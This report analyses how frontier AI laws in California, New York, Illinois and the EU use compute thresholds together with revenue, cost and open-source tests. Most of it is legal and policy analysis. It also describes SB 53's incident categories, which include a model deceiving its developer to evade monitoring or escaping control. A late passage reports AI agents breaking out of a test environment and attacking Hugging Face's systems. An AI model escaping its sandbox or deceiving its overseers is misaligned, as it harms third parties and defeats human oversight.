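# Revenue, firm size and open-source status as additional tests in frontier AI laws

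## Why do frontier AI laws ask about more than training compute?

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union has similar rules in its much broader AI Act. The state laws are meant to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. Developers must typically publish a safety plan, assess their models' dangers and report serious incidents.

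Few organisations build frontier models, so each law needs a rule for identifying them. All four laws start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The three state laws set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". Each law also has a second test. In the state laws, it is based on the developer's revenue. In the AI Act, it is based on the model's licence. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's transparency duties for general-purpose models, unless they carry systemic risk.

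### What a compute threshold measures

A developer trains a model by running a huge amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic operations. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full capacity for a week. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 10,000 such chips for a full year to reach 10^26 operations. In practice, it would need more chips or more time, because real chips never run at full capacity.

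The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as training compute grows. Lower error has tended to bring better performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it. These links are all imperfect, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

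Heim and Koessler still defend training compute as a threshold, mostly on practical grounds. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so a law can require good security before there is a model to steal. Cloud providers can check how much compute was used without seeing how the model works. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will normally end up with a weaker model. Capability tests track danger more closely, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and risk is even harder to test. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter to identify models for attention, then choose safeguards based on later evaluation.

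Compute also costs money. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run in 2024 cost about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25. A high enough compute threshold would therefore exempt smaller developers automatically, as Toner and Fist noted in their summary of workshops on the subject held by two Washington research centres. Laws would not need a separate test of a developer's size if a compute threshold were enough to exempt small developers.

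A training compute threshold limits a law to the largest firms only as long as compute stays expensive. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. On that trend, a $70 million training run would cost about $7 million seven years later. The same threshold would then catch much smaller firms, which is the main worry behind tests of revenue or cost.

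Technical progress also has the opposite effect, because it reduces the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Better algorithms get the same performance from fewer operations, and developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that companies were also getting gains from "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while it answers a question. A count of training operations excludes that computation. He also reported signs that ever-larger training runs were reaching their limits. Others disputed this at the time, but his legal point doesn't depend on it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, offered a partial answer. They argued that when models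 use the same amount of computation to answer a question, the one with more training still tends to do better.

Compute thresholds are harder to apply to specialised models. AI tools for biology need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, accordingly set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools at all, because data quality matters more to their performance and a threshold that low would cover a great many developers.

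Toner and Fist were less confident than Heim and Koessler that a compute threshold would be hard to game. They compared it with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large sums into smaller ones. Strict duties above the threshold would give developers a similar reason to count their compute in ways that keep the total below it.

### The forms a second test can take

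A second test is any condition other than training compute that decides whether a duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of experts wrote for the state's governor, sorts possible measures into four kinds: properties of the developer, such as headcount; the cost of building the model; properties of the model, such as its score on a hacking benchmark; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. Openness, which the report treats separately, could also be a test. Open models are associated with benefits to science and competition, but malicious actors may find them easier to misuse.

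How a statute joins the measure to compute matters as much as the choice of measure. The examples below are invented.

- An "and" test narrows the law. A statute covers models above 10^26 operations *and* only if the developer has more than 1,000 employees. A laboratory with 200 staff and an enormous model owes nothing.
- An "or" test widens it. A statute covers models above 10^26 operations *or* with more than 50 million users, so a cheaply trained model that becomes very popular comes in.
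- A tier splits the duties. Everyone above 10^26 operations must report accidents, but only developers with more than $1 billion in revenue must also pay for an outside audit.
- An exemption takes duties away from a group that the law would otherwise cover. Every developer above 10^25 operations must publish technical documentation, except universities.
- An exemption can also lapse. Developers who publish their model's parameters may skip the documentation, unless the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's treatment of open-source models has this general shape.

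An exemption for small firms and an "and" test that covers only large ones can exclude exactly the same developers, but an exemption gives the legislature procedural choices that a plain "and" test does not. Arnold and Bernardo point out that a legislature can make an exemption temporary or permanent, can let developers certify themselves or require a regulator's approval, and can ask for evidence, for example that a model has been in use for months without adding to a given risk. In Toner and Fist's broader framing, a legislature can either start with a narrow definition and add criteria that bring in more models, or start with a broad one and let companies show why they should be exempt.

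### Developers caught and developers missed

The grid shows the consequences for four imaginary developers. It uses the state laws' figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

| | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue of $500 million or less |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute above 10^26** | Northgate sells a chatbot worldwide and takes in $8 billion | Larkspur is two years old, lives on investors' money and takes in $30 million |
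| **Compute of 10^26 or less** | Halden is a supermarket chain with a small recipe assistant and takes in $20 billion | Petrel has twelve staff and a model that designs proteins, and takes in $2 million |

A law with only a compute threshold covers Northgate and Larkspur. If companies must also meet a revenue threshold, the law no longer covers Larkspur, whose revenue is too low. If meeting either threshold is enough, the law covers Larkspur but also the supermarket. A tiered law covers both Northgate and Larkspur and gives Larkspur fewer duties.

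Lawyers call a rule under-inclusive when it misses cases its makers meant to cover, and over-inclusive when it covers cases they did not. Covering Halden's recipe assistant is clearly over-inclusive. Covering Northgate could be too, if its model is large but turns out to be harmless. Leaving out Larkspur looks under-inclusive, since its model may be as capable as Northgate's and the harm a terrorist could do with it does not depend on the company's finances.

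How to judge Larkspur's lighter treatment depends on what the law is for, however. If the sole aim is to prevent catastrophes, its low revenue seems irrelevant, except insofar as a firm with few customers also has few users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also aims for duties that are proportionate to the risk and that organisations have the resources to comply with. Someone who gives that second aim enough weight can accept Larkspur's lighter treatment as a worthwhile trade-off. Much of the disagreement about revenue tests is about this cell of the grid.

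Suppose Petrel's protein model can design a toxin. None of the versions above covers Petrel, because it falls below both the compute and revenue thresholds, and lowering them enough to cover it would also cover thousands of harmless firms. Requiring firms to meet a revenue threshold as well as a compute threshold can fix over-inclusion by exempting low-revenue firms that cross the compute threshold, but it cannot bring in dangerous models that fall below it. To cover those models, a law needs an alternative criterion, such as a test of what the model can do, though capabilities are difficult to measure.

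### SB 1047 and the veto

Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener brought before California's legislature in 2024, was the first prominent attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces how the bill's definition of a "covered model" changed. Under the version that the state Senate passed in May, a model was covered if it met either of two tests: it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or it was trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law from becoming outdated as training became more efficient.

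Critics said SB 1047 would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the capability test and required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million at average cloud prices. The second test had been there to catch models that the compute threshold missed, but now it exempted cheaper models that the threshold would have caught. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor was set in the statute and would have changed only with inflation. Supporters used the floor as a selling point. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said that the vast majority of AI startups would have few or no new duties.

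*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* holds that the bill's $100 million cost floor would have exempted no models at first, because a training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than that. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million. On their figure, a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill covered it, though they describe the rental price behind the estimate as rather optimistic. Under either estimate, the cost floor would have exempted larger training runs as chips improved.

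The bill placed heavy duties on covered developers. Under its text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a developer had to be able to shut a model down completely, follow a written safety protocol and hire an independent auditor every year. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that opponents also attacked the bill for creating new liability for harms and making cloud companies check who their customers were.

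Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He leaned towards judging systems by where and how people deploy them. The blogger TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that this approach is backwards, because once an unsafe model exists, nobody can enforce limits on what its users do with it.

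Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill. It kept the 10^26 training-compute threshold that Newsom had criticised and reserved its most extensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. After the veto, Newsom had convened a working group, which produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and advised against thresholds based on a developer's own properties, such as revenue. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) quotes the group's warning that such thresholds "may inadvertently ignore key players".

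The usual reply to the charge of inconsistency is that SB 53 requires far less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official bill analysis, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch" because it mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder proxies should carry lighter and less final duties supports this reply. A rough measure of size may be good enough to decide who must publish a safety plan, even if it is too rough to decide who may release a model.

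This addresses Newsom's complaint about strict standards for harmless uses. It does much less to address his complaint about small models, because a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations falls outside SB 53's disclosure rules, just as it would have fallen outside SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote of balancing innovation with public safety but did not return to his complaint about small models.

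## What does California's $500 million revenue test change?

SB 53 places some duties on every frontier developer and many more on those with over $500 million in revenue. All must publish a short description of each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk and leave safety staff free to report dangers. Only large frontier developers must also publish a safety plan, summarise their risk assessments and report on the models they use in-house, and only they face fines under SB 53.

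### Whose revenue counts, and for which year

The statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates" had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Each part of that definition affects which developers count as large.

Revenue alone never brings a company under the law, because the company must first be a frontier developer. A company becomes one when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts a training run that it intends to take that far. The count includes the original run and any later training that the developer applies to the model. A start-up that downloads another company's frontier model and adapts it using little computing power seems to stay outside, since the definition is based on the computing power that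 "the person has used, or intends to use". The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for a related clarification that a frontier developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The enacted text has no such clause.

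SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues". In ordinary usage, the term means what a business takes in before subtracting costs. A developer can therefore lose billions of dollars a year and still count as large. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a start-up that has raised $5 billion and sold very little counts as small. Its valuation, headcount and training budget make no difference.

The definition counts all of a company's revenue, from any line of business anywhere in the world. Halden, the imaginary supermarket chain, would become a large frontier developer if it trained a model above 10^26 operations, even if the model earned nothing. The working group advised against such thresholds partly because they "may not distinguish between the entire business and the AI-specific subset", a passage that the trade groups' letter quotes. The problem is mostly theoretical under SB 53, because the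 compute threshold already leaves out companies that are only experimenting with AI, and a company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford to comply.

Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share an owner with it. Counting their revenue stops a rich company from escaping the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory into a subsidiary with little income. But the statute does not define "control", which matters for laboratories that depend on a big investor. For example, if a cloud company with $100 billion in revenue owns 30 percent of a laboratory that takes in $50 million, the laboratory is a large frontier developer only if that stake gives the cloud company control, however much money and hardware the cloud company supplies.

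Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer's status is fixed for twelve months at a time unless its affiliates change. A company can check last year's accounts to see which duties apply, which would be harder if the test followed its current sales. However, a fast-growing developer keeps its lighter duties until the following January. The $500 million figure is not adjusted for inflation, unlike the $100 million cost floor in SB 1047, so it will gradually cover companies that are smaller in real terms unless the Legislature changes it. A state department must recommend updates every year.

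### Duties on each side of the line

| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from gagging or punishing safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
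| Write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use of models | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

SB 53 also applies to developers below the revenue line, as the first four rows show, though people often describe it as a law for large developers only. The mistake is understandable, because the bill's official title is "Artificial intelligence models: large developers". In their letter on the 5 September version, the trade groups claimed that the bill covered models above the compute threshold "but only if" their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Senator Wiener corrected this at a hearing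 on 11 September, telling members that companies below the revenue line would still have "a more limited obligation", according to the transcript published as CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

That obligation is very limited. The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Wiener described these as "basic high level safety details", which overstates what they cover. A smaller developer could satisfy the last four by listing English and Spanish, text and images, office work, and a ban on illegal use. It would not have to disclose that its model can help someone design a pathogen, or whether anyone had tested for this. The ban on misleading statements prohibits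 it from lying about catastrophic risk but doesn't require it to discuss that risk.

A large developer must disclose much more. Its safety framework must explain how it determines whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each release, it must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under the framework and their findings. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of this. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers define their own protocols, publish them and then have to follow them. A weak framework may therefore be lawful, though outsiders can read it and object.

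The difference between the tiers is greatest for models that a developer keeps to itself. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes such as use or modification. Giving outsiders access mainly to test or develop the model doesn't count. A large developer that uses an unreleased model in-house must still assess the risks and send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A smaller developer could run an equally powerful model internally for a year without publishing or submitting anything, unless a critical safety incident occurred. The Assembly committee warned in its analysis that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

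Incident reporting applies to developers of both sizes, but few events will qualify. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

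- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and death or injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A developer has no duty to report the theft of a model if nobody has yet been harmed. It must report a qualifying incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

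Most of SB 53 concerns frontier models, but its whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models in general, including those below 10^26 operations. Wiener told the hearing that these protections would cover smaller models as well, and they do, but only when the employer is a frontier developer. SB 53 therefore protects an engineer who reports a danger from a much smaller model only if the same company has also trained a frontier model.

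### A start-up crosses the line

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary start-up with a frontier model, earned its $30 million in revenue in 2026. It is then a smaller frontier developer for all of 2027, so when it releases a model in February, it publishes the seven basic items. Its revenue for the year passes $500 million in October and reaches $620 million by the end of December. When it releases a second, stronger model in November, it again has to publish only the basic report, because the test still uses its 2026 revenue.

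On 1 January 2028 Larkspur becomes a large frontier developer. SB 53 has no grace period, so a careful company would write its framework in the autumn, as soon as it expected its revenue to pass $500 million. The framework must apply to all its frontier models, including the two it has already released. Larkspur must also set up the anonymous channel, give monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and start reporting to the state on internal use. Its next release needs the full transparency report, but the November model needs one only if Larkspur substantially modifies it. A company in this position would have a reason to release a model in December rather than January.

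Suppose Larkspur then loses many customers to a competitor and its 2028 revenue falls to $450 million. From January 2029 it is a smaller frontier developer again and may stop following its framework, although its models are as dangerous as they were in December.

The law's wording doesn't settle how a takeover would affect the calculation. If a company with $3 billion in 2026 revenue had bought Larkspur in June 2027, the two would have become affiliates that day. On the most natural reading, Larkspur would have become large at once, because the two companies' combined revenue in the preceding year exceeded $500 million. But Larkspur's lawyers might argue that only companies already affiliated with it in 2026 should count.

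### A penalty clause for large developers only

The penalty clause, section 22757.15, begins with the words "A large frontier developer that fails". It applies when such a developer doesn't publish or submit a required document, makes a banned false statement, doesn't report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

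Smaller developers share three of these duties in whole or in part, but the clause sets no fine for breaking them. If two companies each conceal the same kind of critical safety incident, the one with $600 million in revenue risks a penalty of up to $1 million, while the one with $400 million risks no penalty under SB 53. Legislators in both chambers had notice of this, since the Assembly committee's analysis and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) both describe the penalty as one for large frontier developers. Neither analysis explains the choice. It may stem from earlier drafts of the bill, which put the reporting and publication duties on large developers alone.

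The fines are modest for large developers. The maximum of $1 million for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million line, although several violations could add up. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties for a first offence of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. The trade groups still called $1 million excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state penalised it, but the enacted text doesn't grant this.

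### What holds smaller developers to their duties

Breaking a duty remains unlawful even where SB 53 sets no fine for it, and the whistleblower chapter gives developers one reason to comply. Suppose Larkspur is still a smaller frontier developer when its model contributes to a disaster, and its managers decide not to report it. If a safety engineer tells the Attorney General and Larkspur dismisses her, she can sue. Once she shows that her disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal, Larkspur must meet the demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence" to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make Larkspur pay her legal fees if she wins.

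Her lawsuit, however, would compensate her for the dismissal without penalising Larkspur for the missing report. A lawsuit like this also depends on someone at the company knowing about the incident and being willing to speak. The chapter covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a start-up may have few or none. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which protects people who report suspected violations of any law. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Assembly Appropriations Committee also found that the bill "does not clearly specify the entity responsible" for enforcing the whistleblower rules. The same analysis lists expected costs for the courts and for the Labor Commissioner, the official who handles many workplace complaints in California.

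The Attorney General could also act under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general consumer law that bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices and has no revenue threshold. California courts have long allowed a breach of another statute to count as the unlawful practice. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a smaller developer acts unlawfully when it ignores SB 53's reporting duties, and ask a court to order it to comply.

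The developer would answer that the Legislature deliberately left smaller companies out of the penalty clause, so the state should not use another statute to penalize them. The Attorney General has a good reply in SB 53's closing provisions, which state that the Act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". That reply seems strongest where the state seeks only an order to publish a report or disclose an incident, and is weaker where the state seeks money, because the Legislature decided whom to fine under SB 53.

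A November 2026 lawsuit shows how far these general laws can go without SB 53's revenue test. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had demanded information from OpenAI and was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. It sued on 16 November. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

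California alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

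OpenAI was one of the three companies that Wiener named at the 2025 hearing as examples of those that should carry the heavier duties, so its size is not at issue in the case. The state's legal theories don't depend on size either. The Attorney General could have brought the same claims against a company with $30 million in revenue if its models had attacked someone else's servers. This only partly addresses concerns about the penalty clause, because the state sued over an attack that was already public. An incident report is most valuable when the public doesn't yet know what happened. That is also when a smaller developer has the most to gain from staying silent, and SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that does so.

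### From no revenue test to $500 million

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. By 8 July the bill required developers to publish safety protocols and defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the bill had no dollar threshold, unlike SB 1047 and New York's bill at the time.

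On 16 July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to add a second condition for coverage, $100 million in annual revenue. The committee's analysis for that day's hearing, *SB 53* (2025), gives the purpose as "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The same amendments made the bill stricter for the companies still covered, which would have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own protocols.

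The revenue threshold had risen to $500 million in the bill's 2 September version, according to the floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The threshold still applied in addition to the bill's other criteria, so a company with less revenue did not have to produce a safety protocol, transparency report or incident report.

The amendments of 5 September replaced the "and" test with two tiers, with basic duties for frontier developers, a new category, and the full set for large frontier developers. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the hearing on 11 September that the final changes added "new transparency requirements for small developers". The higher revenue threshold exempted companies earning between $100 million and $500 million from the heavier duties, but the new lower tier brought every company above 10^26 operations back under the law.

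On most other points the bill did become weaker between July and September. The Assembly committee's September analysis lists the changes and explains that they were meant to address opponents' concerns:

- The audits due to start in 2030 disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state.
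- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which left out the external testers and auditors whom developers often hire.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm. In the July text, any theft of a model's parameters had counted.
- The Attorney General lost the power to rewrite the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

The analysis gives no calculation to support choosing $500 million over $100 million. The higher figure didn't satisfy the trade groups either. They argued in their letter that the bill should look at "model risk, not developer size", and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful and potentially risky models. They overlooked the new lower tier, which requires smaller frontier developers to report disasters. Their objection still partly holds, because those developers don't have to tell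 anyone how they assess the chance of a disaster.

At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener about malicious actors with less than $500 million in revenue, who would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that few laboratories can afford a run of 10^26 operations and that the bill would cover the large models those laboratories were known to be building. He didn't want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, because start-ups lack the resources, and he called the result a balance. He added that someone determined to break the law can do so in any field. Bauer-Kahan said that whistleblowers inside such companies could alert the authorities.

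Wiener's last point is fair about criminals, since a disclosure rule won't stop a company that plans to cause harm, whatever its revenue. It doesn't address the more ordinary case of an honest start-up that is short of money and in a hurry. Such a company would probably obey a rule requiring it to publish a risk assessment, but the revenue test exempts it.

The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly then passed it by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate by 29 to 8 on 13 September.

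### The Legislature's own reservations

SB 53 opens with findings that explain the Legislature's thinking but impose no duties. In finding (k), the Legislature calls for a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". This wording links being small with being behind the frontier. The two often go together, but the revenue test matters only when a company is small and not behind. A company that is both small and well behind would normally fall below the law's compute threshold anyway, whereas a smaller frontier developer has, by definition, trained or begun to train a model above the same threshold as its larger rivals.

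In finding (n), the Legislature distinguishes company size from distance behind the frontier. It says that models "developed by smaller companies or that are behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The Legislature thus presents the lighter treatment of smaller companies as a judgement about present conditions that it might have to revise.

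Under the July version of the bill, if the Attorney General concluded that less well-resourced developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal for managing it. The office could not have extended the law to those developers by itself. The enacted text drops that duty and the Attorney General's power over the definitions. The Department of Technology may still recommend changes to the definitions, but it is instructed to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers".

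## Why did New York replace its compute-cost test, and what did Illinois attach to the revenue line?

New York first measured a developer's size by its spending on computing power. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with that test in June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it, and in March 2026 she signed the rewrite, which replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Illinois adopted the same revenue test in July 2026 and also uses it to decide which developers must hire an independent auditor every year.

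### A test based on spending

The original Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), placed all its duties on "large developers". A company became one if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A model could count as a frontier model in two ways:

- It took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
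- Its developer made it by distilling a model of that kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The Act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The clause was needed because training the smaller model can take far fewer than 10^26 operations.

The distillation clause covered fewer developers than it seems to. Suppose a start-up called Finch distils the chatbot of Northgate, the imaginary company with $8 billion in revenue, for $6 million. Finch's model is a frontier model, but Finch is not a large developer until its total spending on such models passes $100 million, so it could make 16 of them without taking on any duties. The clause mattered more for Northgate, which was already a large developer. If Northgate distilled its own chatbot into a phone version for $8 million, it would need a written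 safety protocol before releasing it.

Some law-firm summaries misstate these tests. The original Act, as Hochul signed it, applies the $5 million figure only to distilled models and has no audit duty. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* reports that it covered companies that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and required an annual audit. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate did contain that $5 million condition. Mondaq's January 2026 note, *New York's RAISE Act*, combines the new revenue test with the old cost and distillation tests, though the new test never applied alongside the old ones.

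### From spending to revenue

The amendment, Senate Bill 8828, repealed and replaced the original article. The table compares the original with the new text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | Signed December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | General-purpose models above 10^26 operations |
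| Developers covered | Those with over $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models | All frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Limit on release | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Large developers | All frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers only |

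The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, around 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the start date to 1 January 2027. On a plain reading, the cost test was in force for about a week.

The change helps companies like Larkspur, the imaginary start-up with a frontier model and $30 million in revenue. If its training run cost $120 million, the original Act would have imposed every duty on it, including the limit on release. Under the amended Act, it must publish the same seven basic items that California requires and report critical safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of companies with heavier duties.

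The amended Act also covers some developers that the original did not, because the original excluded models that used more than 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million to train. On Heim and Koessler's figures for rental costs and falling chip prices, a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would cost about $72 million in 2026. Under the amended Act, the developer of such a model has at least the basic duties, and the full set if its revenue is above $500 million.

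The amended Act probably doesn't cover Northgate's phone version. The Act counts the computation used in a model's original training run and in any later changes to that model. Distillation trains a separate model, so the computation used to train the larger one doesn't seem to count. Northgate would not need to publish a transparency report for the phone version, even if it were nearly as capable as the chatbot.

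### Who wanted the change

A New York governor has a lot of leverage over a bill the legislature has already passed. Lawmakers traditionally don't send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, and she can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsor and the legislative leaders, according to MultiState. The RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June 2025 but didn't reach Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025).

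According to City & State (2025), Hochul opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and lawmakers agreed to use it as the base with a few additions. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March.

Alignment with California is the best-documented reason for the new test. Hochul said in her signing statement, published in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Mondaq's January note attributes the $500 million figure to her effort to match California. She signed the original bill a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Matching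 state laws are harder to attack as a patchwork, though Hochul doesn't make that argument in her statement.

Sources also document industry pressure, but only for the rewrite as a whole. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying by technology companies. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* adds that industry groups which had held fundraisers for her pushed hard for the changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, campaigned against the original bill. It objected to the bill's coverage of distilled models and warned of a chilling effect on open-source developers and the start-ups that build on their work.

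No company in these accounts asks specifically for a revenue test. The largest developers had little reason to care which test applied, since both cover them. California's trade groups had objected to judging developers by size at all. Companies with expensive models and low revenue were the most likely to benefit from the switch.

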